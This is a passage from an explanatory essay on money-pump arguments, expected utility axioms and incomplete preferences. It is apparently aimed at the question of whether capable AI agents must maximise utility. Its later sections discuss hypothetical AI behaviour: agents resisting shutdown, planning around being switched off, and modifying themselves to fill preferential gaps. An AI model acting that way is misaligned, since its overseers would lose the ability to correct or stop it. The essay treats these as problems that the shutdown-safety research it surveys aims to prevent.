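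Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to choose against a preference that takes into account everything one cares about. The woman does this when the first die shows 9. She prefers to take the $1 million she can now have for certain, but she turns it down because of her plan. The plan was attractive because it gave her a better prospect than the other plans she could have made before the roll. Those plans no longer matter, because her only alternative now is to take the million dollars.

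She could instead revise her preferences when she makes the plan, so that she no longer wants the certain million. Gustafsson says this supports his argument, since she had to abandon her original preferences to avoid exploitation. She could also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. He objects that having made a plan is no reason to follow it, and that a chance she has already missed is a sunk cost. If making a plan removed her ability to break it, she would have an option at the start that the original problem did not include. He argues that if the price of that option is high enough, she faces the same exploitation as before.

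Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, has objected that money-pump arguments judge the agent by two standards. They rely on backward induction, which makes sense if the agent should always pursue what it prefers among the options still open, but they also complain that the agent could have done better, which makes sense if it should do well by the options it had at the start. Gustafsson sees nothing wrong with requiring both, since an expected utility maximiser never has to choose between them.

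Even if that settles what a rational person should do, a capable agent may act differently. Programmers could build a system that fixes a plan at the start and then carries it out. It would keep its money whether or not its later choices were rational in Gustafsson's sense. Training that penalised losses would not favour an agent that satisfied independence over this one, though the two would behave differently. If the resolute agent faces a single choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, it takes the million. When the same choice comes up in the middle of its plan, it takes the 90% chance. No utility function over amounts of money fits both decisions.

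### Continuity

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death. She will not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Continuity requires that some risk be small enough for her to accept.

There can be no general proof that violating continuity exposes an agent to a sure loss, because some agents violate it and can't be exploited this way. Gustafsson describes one, citing an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk. The agent compares two lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome and prefers the one where that chance is lower. If the chances are equal, she compares the lotteries by their chance of the second-worst outcome, and so on. She satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but violates continuity because no improvement elsewhere can make up for even the slightest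 increase in the chance of the worst outcome. She has a single fixed ranking of lotteries and no reason to change her mind halfway through a plan, so no series of trades that she accepts can bring her back to where she started with less money.

What Gustafsson can show is weaker. Let A be two candy bars, B one candy bar and C sudden death. Suppose A−, two candy bars less ten cents, is still better than B for the person in his example. Then

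A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

By transitivity, she prefers A− to the gamble however close p is to 1. If she holds two candy bars with a one-in-a-million chance of death, she will pay ten cents to remove the risk, and she will pay the same if the chance is one in a trillion. That is $100,000 per death avoided in the first case and $100 billion in the second. An expected utility maximiser with finite utilities would refuse to pay the fee once the risk was small enough.

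The reverse case is an agent who will pay a fixed fee for any chance, however small, of some wonderful prize. A seller could take the fee and almost never have to hand over the prize. Gustafsson thinks this is close enough to exploitation to indicate irrationality, though he concedes that the principle may be less plausible here than it is for sure losses. One could object that the agent values the prize infinitely more than the fee. He replies that she should then be willing to pay any finite amount for a tiny improvement in her chances, which he regards as fanatical.

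Bales is not convinced that capable AI systems would have to avoid this. He imagines a system designed to promote wellbeing that treats suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and its goal would then require it to pay a fixed price for any reduction in the chance of that suffering, however small.

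He also doubts that others could easily take advantage of the trait. A swindler might promise the system infinite value in return for £100. The system would have to compare paying him with other ways of using £100 to pursue infinite value, and since he might be lying, paying him probably wouldn't be the best option. This is a good reply to the swindler, but the system would still be fanatical and might spend all its resources on whichever tiny chance of infinite value it judged best.

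An agent that violates only continuity still resembles an expected utility maximiser. It can have several utility functions ranked by priority, compare lotteries by the expected value of the first, and use the next only to break ties. Bales suggests that one could study agents without assuming continuity, or keep it as a simplifying assumption while remembering that nobody has derived it from the avoidance of sure losses.

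### Bets with unknown odds

The VNM axioms apply to lotteries with given probabilities, but an agent often has to bet without knowing the odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. Many people would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red than one that pays $100 if the ball from the second is red. They also prefer the first urn when the tickets pay on black.

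No assignment of probabilities can explain this pattern. The preference about red implies that the chance of red from the second urn is below 50%, and the preference about black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. People with such preferences are called ambiguity-averse. Daniel Ellsberg, who made the pattern famous in 1961, denied that it amounted to "throwing away utility".

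Elga and Gustafsson argue that it does in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (draft, January 2026). Their proof relies on someone announcing, after the draw but before the agent sees the balls, whether the balls' colours match.

If the colours match, the two red tickets pay the same, and so do the two black tickets. The agent then has no reason to prefer either urn. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

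- She likes the red ticket on the second urn at least as much as the red ticket on the first. Her initial preference between the red tickets then disappears or reverses whatever the announcement.
- She still prefers the red ticket on the first urn. Since the colours differ, that ticket pays exactly when the black ticket on the second urn pays, and the red ticket on the second urn pays exactly when the black ticket on the first does. So she now prefers the black ticket on the second urn to the black ticket on the first, although she began with the opposite preference. If the colours match, she is indifferent between the black tickets.

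Either way, there is a pair of tickets for which she favours the first urn now and knows she will not favour it after the announcement. Suppose it is the red pair, and she holds the red ticket on the first urn with a one-cent charge attached. After the announcement she will be free to exchange it for the red ticket on the second urn, and she will do so because of the one-cent charge. At present she would rather lose another cent than make that exchange, so she pays a second cent to avoid both the announcement and the offer. She could have kept her ticket without paying the second cent by refusing to exchange.

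The proof assumes no particular theory of how agents represent unknown odds. It does assume that the agent's preferences stay complete and transitive as she learns, and that she ignores what her tickets would have paid in situations she can now rule out. It also assumes that she is a sophisticated chooser, although Elga and Gustafsson have a variant for naive ones. A resolute chooser would keep her original ticket after the announcement and lose nothing, so the dispute over resolute choice applies here too.

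Elga and Gustafsson add that exploitability is a sign of irrationality only if agents with suitable preferences can avoid it. Otherwise, the argument would imply that every agent is irrational.

### Endless offers

Some critics say that even an expected utility maximiser can lose money if the series of offers never ends. Suppose a man prefers more money to less. He is offered $1, then another $1, and so on without limit, and he can stop at any point and keep what he has. Each offer seems worth accepting, but if he accepts them all, he must return everything and pay $1 of his own.

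Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require a man who looks ahead to accept every offer. If it did, he would foresee at the first offer that he would accept all the later ones and end up a dollar down. He would then do better to refuse the first offer, so rationality couldn't require him to accept it. Rationality can't permit him to accept every offer either, given a slightly stronger form of backward induction that rules out an option if it may lead to something worse than any sensible result of the alternative.

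It is harder to say where he should stop. Whatever amount he leaves with, he could have left with a dollar more. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that he should refuse the first dollar. Any stopping point would be arbitrary, and the man would see no reason to stop when he reached it. This is odd advice, since someone who stops arbitrarily at $1,000 ends up $1,000 better off than someone who follows it.

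However, his defence of money-pump arguments does not depend on that advice. He counts paying for something that one could have kept for free as exploitation, but not passing up a sure gain. The man can avoid the first by stopping at any point, but nobody can avoid the second in this case. Nobody could follow a rule against choosing dominated strategies here either, because every plan that stops is dominated by one that stops a dollar later. The difficulty disappears if the number of offers has a known limit. With a million offers and the same penalty for accepting them all, the man takes 999,999 dollars and refuses the last.

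## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid exploitation?

The candidate with the three contracts and the woman at the switch had a view on every pair of options, and their trouble came from how those views fitted together. An agent with incomplete preferences has no view on some pairs. If nobody can exploit those gaps, the threat of exploitation can't show that capable agents maximise expected utility, because no utility function represents incomplete preferences. That would also weaken Gustafsson's full defences of transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness.

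Like Omohundro, economists have often defended completeness by arguing that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes. But a person can fail to compare options because they are obscure or because working out the comparison would take too long. If she has to choose anyway, she may pick one arbitrarily.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent with no preference between X and Y may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, written X ∥ Y, in which it likes neither option at least as much as the other. A single choice between X and Y won't reveal which. Thornley tells them apart by making one option slightly better and seeing whether the agent then prefers it.

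A woman who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. Suppose she is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg, she was not indifferent. She has a gap in her preferences, and a dollar is too little to close it. The gap may also remain if choosing the egg cost her a dollar.

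Gustafsson stipulates that a gap between two options must survive at least some small worsening of one of them. Without some such test, completeness would have no practical content. As he points out, one could relabel all of an expected utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps, and the agent would be no easier to exploit than before. He also assumes that a gap that survives a worsening of one option survives a worsening of the other, because whatever makes the comparison hard should work in both directions.

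In Gustafsson's view, a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Completeness therefore does not require the woman to store a ranking of every pair, any more than a calculator has to store every sum. She has a gap only if she would not rank the egg and the album even after comparing them.

### Several utility functions instead of one

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses pizza toppings to show why one utility function is not enough, and the same reasoning applies to the egg. If having no preference between two options meant that they had equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg and the egg minus a dollar. Those two would then have the same utility as each other, but she prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar.

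Two utility functions can do the job together:

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: the egg | 1,000 | 400 |
| A−: the egg less $1 | 999 | 399 |
| B: the album | 500 | 800 |

She likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X has at least as high a value as Y on both functions. The egg has a higher value than the egg less a dollar on both, so she prefers the egg. The album has a lower value than either version of the egg on u₁ and a higher value than either on u₂, so she has a gap in each case. Adding a dollar to the egg would still leave a gap between it and the album. If each further dollar adds one to both values, adding $401 would make the egg's value higher than the album's on u₂ as well, and she would then prefer the egg and the cash.

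The economist Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that a single function can still respect every preference such an agent has, giving X a higher expected utility than Y whenever she prefers X. The average of u₁ and u₂ is a function of this kind. But a higher number no longer implies a preference: the average puts the egg at 700 and the album at 650, although she does not prefer the egg. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered an exact equivalence in 2004. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

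X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U.

The VNM theorem covers the case in which one utility function is enough. A similar result holds when the agent has to supply her own probabilities. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for that setting and derives a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the circumstances in which the agent receives it.

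Representing an agent by a set of functions has an odd consequence. Suppose the woman also considers a painting, with a value of 700 on u₁ and 550 on u₂. She has a gap between the painting and the egg, and between the painting and the album. But a coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected value of 750 on u₁ and 600 on u₂, so she prefers the toss to the painting, although she prefers neither of its prizes to the painting. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, a principle forbidding this pattern conflicts with the independence axiom, and it favors giving up independence. So even people who accept incomplete preferences disagree about which other axioms to keep.

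### A pump that permits a loss

Thornley and Gustafsson both discuss a simple money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The woman owns the egg, and a dealer tells her everything he is going to offer:

1. *First choice.* She can keep the egg, or go on.
2. *Second choice.* If she goes on, she must take either the album or the egg less $1.

She does not prefer the egg to the album, so her preferences permit her to go on. At the second choice, she does not prefer the album to the egg less $1, so they also permit her to pay the dollar and take the egg. She would then have paid for an egg she already owned, despite knowing all the offers.

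But at either choice she could do otherwise without acting against any preference, so the pump is non-forcing. The dean's scheme was forcing because the candidate with circular preferences preferred the losing option when she took it. Gustafsson adds that a non-forcing pump is a poor scheme for the dealer. The woman may well take the album, in which case he has swapped it for her egg and made no money.

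A non-forcing pump can still cost an agent money if she settles every gap by tossing a coin. She would go on half the time and pay the dollar in half of those cases, so she would lose a dollar in one round out of four. A dealer who did not care which item he held could repeat the offers with whichever one she owned, and expect to make about $25 in a hundred rounds. An agent with gaps therefore needs a better way of choosing when her preferences don't settle the choice.

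### A rule for rejected options

Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the woman goes on to the second choice, she has turned down the egg. The egg less $1 is worse than the egg, so the rule excludes it. The album is not worse than the egg, so she takes the album. She can also keep the egg at the first choice, and either way she pays nothing.

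The rule did not require her to act against a preference, because she did not prefer the egg minus $1 to the album. The rule is therefore much easier to accept than resolute choice, which can require an agent to refuse what she prefers.

Thornley argues that following his rule never goes against the agent's preferences. Suppose it did when she was choosing between two options, X and Y. Then she prefers X to Y, but the rule excludes X because she earlier turned down a better option, R. Since R ≻ X and X ≻ Y, transitivity implies R ≻ Y, so both options are worse than R. But she knew which offers were coming and could work out where they led, so she would have taken R when she had the chance, and the conflict can't arise. The same reasoning extends to choices among more than two options.

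This proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows all the offers in advance, and that she can reason backward from them. Thornley thinks it is fair to assume foresight, because a loss caused by ignorance or poor reasoning doesn't necessarily mean her preferences are defective. The rule also requires her to remember what she has turned down, so a system that treats each decision afresh could not follow it.

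### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump is non-forcing, but he uses it to derive a principle of caution, which he then uses to build a forcing one. Suppose the woman goes on and then pays the dollar. He argues that this pair of choices is irrational because she has paid for something she could have kept for free, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second choice is not irrational, because she does not prefer the album to the egg less $1, and what she could have had earlier is no longer relevant. The first choice must therefore be irrational. But whether it is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so going on is irrational even if she would have taken the album.

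His forcing pump has four steps. She owns the egg and again knows all the offers:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg with no further offers, or go on.
2. She can pay $2 to keep the egg with no further offers, or go on.
3. She can swap the egg for the album, which ends the matter, or go on.
4. She can swap the egg for the album less $1, or keep the egg without paying.

At the fourth step she might do either, since she has a gap between the two results. At the third step, going on might therefore leave her with the album less $1, which is worse than the album she could take now, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to the album. If she is cautious, she takes the album. So at the second step she is effectively choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might do either. At the first step, going on might leave her with the egg less $2, and could not leave her with anything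 she prefers to the egg less $1. If she is cautious, she pays the dollar, even though she could have kept the egg without paying anything by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. After refusing to pay $1 for the egg, she will not pay $2 for it, and after turning down the album, she will not take the album less $1. So if she refuses to pay at the first step, she can end up only with the egg or the album. Neither is worse than the egg less $1, and the egg is better, so caution now requires her to refuse.

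Gustafsson considers a similar defence, in which an agent keeps to a plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. He agrees that this never makes her choose against a preference, but he objects that it gives her no reason to keep to the plan when the time comes. For example, at the fourth step she has planned to keep the egg. She ruled out the album less $1 because a better plan ended with the album. But the album is no longer on offer, so he sees nothing irrational in her now taking the album less $1.

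This is a serious objection if the rule is meant as a requirement of rationality, since it would require her to give weight to an option that is no longer available. The objection has less force against a prediction that agents will follow the rule. Gustafsson shows at most that she may abandon her plan, and his own principles also permit her to keep to it. An agent that always kept to its plan would make no later choice that he calls irrational, and it would keep its money. Predicting that capable AI systems will have complete preferences requires the further claim that their choices never depend on options they have already passed up. Thornley finds this claim easy to doubt, because a system that takes account of those options avoids the losses without giving up anything it prefers.

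### Is there a theorem that does the job?

Besides money pumps, another possible argument for completeness appeals to "coherence theorems". Writers on AI often cite these as showing that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley goes through the results they cite and argues that none of them shows this.

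| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any mention of loss |
| Savage | A similar equivalence, in which the agent's probabilities also come from her preferences | Any mention of loss |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem, in a different framework | Any mention of loss |
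| Dutch book | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if her probabilities break the rules of probability, or she revises them in the wrong way | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any mention of loss or of preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

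The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. Suppose a man values carrying a good umbrella at 5 and a leaky one at 4, whether or not it rains. He values carrying none at 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather. The leaky umbrella is always worse than the good one, so no probability of rain makes it the best choice. The good umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above 0.5, and carrying none is best if it is below. The undominated policies are the ones that some probability of rain would justify. But the example assumes that the man can give each result a single number, which means he can already compare any two results. If he had a preferential gap between staying dry and having his hands free, he could not assign these numbers.

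Readers who commented on the post objected to its title. One uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles must have a certain property, and the VNM theorem clearly qualifies. He compared the title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. He also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes had meant anything so strong. Thornley answered that he was using the term as those writers had, and that he was disputing a weak claim, that every agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser would choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Under the looser definition, the VNM theorem counts as a coherence theorem, but that does not make the claim Thornley disputes true.

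One can also prove a modest theorem from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to swap any outcome for any other, which is negative if the agent would need to be paid to accept. Suppose also that no seller can profit by taking the agent through a cycle of swaps. Then if the agent would pay to go from A to B, and pay again to go from B to C, it must demand money to go from C back to A. Otherwise the seller could complete the cycle and keep the agent's payments. The theorem rules out cyclic preferences, but it assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, which amounts to assuming completeness.

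The argument over the title is therefore mostly about words. A theorem that assumes completeness gives no reason to expect completeness, whatever we call the theorem. More substantially, the same commenter asked Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley has since proposed that preferential gaps could help make AI systems that don't resist being shut down. That proposal would fail if the gaps made a system waste what it values.

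### Guarantees for whole decision trees

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) set out to prove that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. He distinguishes two levels of protection. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, so that its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps don't work on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

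Some otherwise attractive rules fail the requirement about gains. John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps should swap only when it strictly prefers what it would get. This rule protects the woman from the dealer, because she keeps her egg. But suppose she can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus $1. She does not prefer the album to the egg, so she refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. Thornley's rule, read literally, does not prevent this either, since at the first step she has not yet turned anything down. To get the dollar, she must also notice that making the first swap could lead to something better than the egg and to nothing worse.

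| Rule | What she may end up with when the dealer's last offer is the egg less $1 | What she may end up with when his last offer is the egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose freely in a gap | Egg, album, or egg less $1 | Egg, album, or egg plus $1 |
| Swap only for something strictly better | Egg | Egg |
| Never take anything worse than what you turned down | Egg or album | Egg, album, or egg plus $1 |
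| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Egg or album | Album, or egg plus $1 |

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, avoids both the loss and the missed gain. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option she likes less than another available option. She then eliminates any option she considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until she can eliminate no more. The remaining options are strongly maximal, and she may choose any of them.

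Petersen applies this to plans. Let M(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those still open at point n. In slightly simplified notation, the agent may follow plan p at n if and only if

(a) p ∈ M(n), and

(b) there is no plan q ∈ M(n) and no earlier point m such that q ∈ M(m) but p ∉ M(m).

In words, the plan must be acceptable (strongly maximal) now, and there must be no other acceptable plan that was also acceptable earlier, when this one was not. At the second choice the dealer offers, the album and the egg less $1 are both acceptable. At the first choice, the album was acceptable but the egg less $1 was not, because the agent prefers the egg, which was also available. Condition (b) therefore excludes the egg less $1. The condition only narrows the set of plans that the agent already finds acceptable, so it never makes her choose against a preference.

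The proofs require only what Bradley calls Suzumura consistency, not full transitivity. Suzumura consistency forbids any circle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. This makes an agent unexploitable when it knows the result of every choice, even if it considers each offer in isolation. A forcing pump would have to lead the woman from the egg to the egg less $1 by swaps that her preferences require. Since she prefers the egg to the egg less $1, her preferences would then form a forbidden circle. Gustafsson's four-step pump is no exception, because it relies on his principle of caution as well as her preferences.

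Opportunism takes more, and Petersen treats the different ways of handling a series of choices separately.

*Naive choosers.* An agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality to pick its favourite plan afresh at every point is opportunistic when it knows the result of every choice. It never comes to reject a plan it once found acceptable, or to accept one it once rejected. The result extends to uncertain events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do after them. That condition would fail if, for example, someone filled a box today according to a forecast of what the agent would do tomorrow. Naive choice did badly with the Allais switch because the woman's preference reversed when the die came up 9. Petersen's agent judges plans by a fixed set of utility functions that each obey independence, so no news can reverse its preferences in that way.

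A sophisticated agent plans by backward induction, which can't proceed when a tie or a gap in the agent's preferences keeps it from predicting a later choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that the agent suppose in turn that it would choose each unresolved option, solve the rest of the problem on that supposition, and compare the results. With this method and Petersen's rule, a sophisticated agent is opportunistic even when probabilities depend on its later plans.

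The guarantee fails if Bradley's simpler rule replaces Petersen's. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a gap between A and C. Suzumura consistency allows this pattern, although transitivity forbids it. The agent can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. If it supposes that it would later choose B, it takes A. If it supposes that it would choose C, it finds A and C both acceptable, so it may end up with C. But in a single choice among all three, the agent would reject B because it prefers A, and reject C because it regards C as equally good as B. By that standard, it should have taken A. Backward induction allows this outcome because it never compares all three options together, whereas Petersen's rule checks each plan against every option available at the start.

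A *resolute chooser* picks an acceptable plan at the outset and always carries it out. It gets the guarantee almost by definition, so Petersen omits a formal proof.

The theorems about opportunism assume that the agent knows which choices it may face, though not necessarily how chance events will turn out. An agent that believes the only alternative to the egg is the album may keep the egg, and then discover that it could have swapped the album for the egg plus $1. Complete preferences would not have prevented this, because an agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album could have made the same choice and had the same regret.

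## Would incomplete preferences last?

An agent that can avoid every loss its preferential gaps might cause may still not keep those gaps. It might find that it does better with fewer of them, or it might come to act as if its preferences were complete, which writers on the subject call trammelling.

### A committee where everyone has a veto

In 2019, Wentworth proposed modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents. Each subagent has its own utility function, and the committee swaps what it has for something else only if every member agrees. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can be modelled as a committee of two. One member, with utility function u₁, vetoes swapping the egg for the album, and the other, with u₂, vetoes swapping back, so she keeps whichever she already has. The members need not be real parts of her mind, since the model only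 describes her choices.

Wentworth was thinking of financial markets, where a trade needs the consent of both sides. He concluded that a market could waste nothing and still have no utility function of its own. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell withdrew that conclusion after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares pointed out that members of a market can make contracts.

Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and rate three of the toppings like this:

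| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David have one pizza and will get a few random offers to swap it for another. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, each promises not to use his veto. If mushroom is swapped for anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 2. If anchovy is swapped for pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If both swaps are equally likely, both friends expect to gain. If the swap to pepperoni is twice as likely as the other, David can agree to allow it only half the time. The committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so its preferences no longer have gaps.

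### The gain from agreeing in advance

The gain is easier to calculate with only two possible offers. Suppose Ana and Ben spend their evenings together and each can veto a plan. A friend will offer them either opera tickets or football tickets, with equal probability. The opera would change Ana's utility by +6 and Ben's by −2, and the football would change Ana's by −2 and Ben's by +6. They have four possible plans, with these expected results:

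| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the opera | 3 | −1 |
| Accept only the football | −1 | 3 |
| Accept either offer | 2 | 2 |

If they wait for the offer and then vote, one of them will veto it and both will get 0. If they agree in advance to accept whatever comes, each can expect ½ · 6 + ½ · (−2) = 2. They then behave like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities.

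*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this. Suppose an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the agent can do better by its original preferences if it fills in some of the gaps in them, at random if necessary. An agent with no such trio of options already behaves as if it had a utility function. They conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to commit to more complete ones, or to modify themselves to have them.

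They offered this as a sketch and listed its weak points. The friends consider only the next offer when they trade, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract. That is odd for people, but it could happen if the contract came from a designer, natural selection or a training process. The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. If Ana thought the friend had a 90% chance of bringing football tickets, she would expect to lose 1.2 by agreeing to accept either offer, so she would not sign.

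Real markets are some evidence that such obstacles matter, since most economists deny that a single utility function describes most of them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the argument applied to those markets without friction, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. The obstacles would probably be smaller inside one agent, whose imagined members share beliefs and can't cheat each other.

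### Choosing a whole plan

Petersen thinks the argument rests on a wrong assumption about how the agent chooses. In a comment under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he says Wentworth and Lorell's agent considers only the next step and keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative. His own agent compares whole plans, and he had proved that it avoids both sure losses and missed gains.

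For Ana and Ben, his approach rules out refusing both offers, because accepting either one is better for both people. It allows the other three plans, since none is better than another for both. An agent with these two utility functions can therefore get the expected gain of 2 without deciding whether it would rather accept only the opera.

To be sure of the gain, the agent must keep to the plan it chose. If it forgets its plan and chooses afresh when the opera tickets arrive, it may turn them down, as the football-only plan allows. But it might already have turned down the football tickets, as the opera-only plan allows, and then it would have refused everything.

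However, each plan that the agent may choose is also the best plan for some agent with complete preferences. Give Ana's utility a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1−w. The opera is worth accepting if

6w − 2(1−w) > 0, that is, if w > ¼,

and the football is worth accepting if w < ¾. A weight above ¾ favours accepting only the opera, a weight below ¼ favours accepting only the football, and a weight in between favours accepting either. No weight favours refusing both. Anyone who watches the agent carry out its plan can therefore explain everything it does with a single utility function.

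### Does trammelling happen at the start?

Wentworth made this complaint in his reply to Petersen, arguing that Petersen had moved all the trammelling to the first step instead of preventing it. The agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans, and from then on it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan includes stopping people from switching the agent off, it is little comfort that another plan would also have been acceptable.

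Petersen distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit from what the agent happens to do. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But it still doesn't prefer hay to water, and next time it might go to the water.

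The difference can show up when the woman faces new options. Suppose she is offered the album or the egg with an extra dollar, and she chooses the album. An observer who assumes her preferences are complete might record her as indifferent between these options. He would predict that she will always choose the album with an extra dollar over the egg with an extra dollar. If she has a gap, she may choose either, so he will sometimes be wrong.

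This is a good answer to the question of whether her preferences have changed, but a weaker answer to Wentworth, because if she had foreseen the second choice, it would have been part of her original plan. The gap would then show up only if one compared her with other people who had the same preferences, or if she could start again. Wentworth wanted to know whether a capable agent would keep turning down chances to spend resources on moving between two options it can't compare, and the exchange did not settle that. Petersen said he had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it combined his rule with the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

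Another commenter pointed to offers like the dealer's, where the woman must swap her egg for the album before she can get the egg plus $1. In the commenter's version, the middle option represents being switched off, so an agent that makes the first swap might arrange to be switched off for a while and come back in a better position. Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent either stop at the middle option or go on to the improved one. But either way the agent must first give up what it started with, so the prospect of the improvement has already led it to choose one incomparable option over another.

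### Options the agent didn't foresee

Petersen's argument about the mule assumes that the agent knows which choices it may face. He also has theorems about agents that are surprised by later choices. If the agent only discovers more choices among the same outcomes, no trammelling occurs, and it remains as free as before to pick among the outcomes it originally found acceptable.

New outcomes can remove some of this freedom. Suppose the woman turns down the egg and takes the album, and the dealer then unexpectedly offers her the egg in exchange for the album and $1. Since she has already turned down the egg, Petersen's rule requires her to keep the album, so in this choice she acts as if she preferred it.

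Petersen proved a limit on how far this can go. Suppose a tenant can rank any two flats in the same city but can't compare any two in different cities. If there are flats in three cities, his outcomes fall into three classes, one for each city. Whatever unexpected choices he meets, the rule will leave him free to choose among at least three flats, the best in each city. In general, the rule always leaves at least as many options open as there are classes.

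The proof requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The woman with the egg doesn't satisfy this condition. She can compare the egg plus $401 with both the egg and the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album. The limit therefore applies only to gaps that no improvement can close, which excludes many ordinary gaps.

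Some cases also remain unproved. Petersen has only the conceptual argument, developed with Eric Chen, for agents that know which choices they may face. He left out agents that face both unforeseen choices and chance events, though he expected his main conclusions to hold for them too.

### Is there always a simpler agent without gaps?

Some critics argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, and that the complete agent would usually be simpler. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concluded that if a complete agent could have produced the same behaviour, we should just build that agent.

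Such a counterpart can exist. An agent that maximises the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities never chooses a dominated plan, and it doesn't have to remember which plan it chose or what it turned down. But if this agent is indifferent between two options, adding a cent to one makes it prefer that one, whereas a cent doesn't give the agent with incomplete preferences a preference it lacked. That difference is a nuisance if one only wants the agent to get things done, but it is the reason to want incomplete preferences if one wants the agent not to care about something.

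The claim matters more as a prediction about training. If an agent with complete preferences and an agent with gaps in its preferences would earn the same reward, a training method that tends to find the simpler agent would tend to produce the complete one, even if the gaps would have done no harm. A developer who wants the gaps would have to use a reward that agents with complete preferences can't earn in full.

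A different problem is that an agent might fill the gaps in its preferences by modifying itself. An agent that already avoids dominated plans gains nothing, by its own preferences, from filling its gaps, but it may have no reason to keep the gaps either. It may find it acceptable to become an agent that maximises the sum of its two utility functions. It would then have a reason not to change back, because an agent with gaps might choose a plan with a lower sum. An agent with gaps that occasionally modified itself at random could therefore end up with complete preferences and keep them.

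### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley wants agents to have gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist being switched off. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he notes that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when asked, but that nobody has found a reliable way to create one. He therefore looks for a safeguard that would work even if the agent had the wrong goals.

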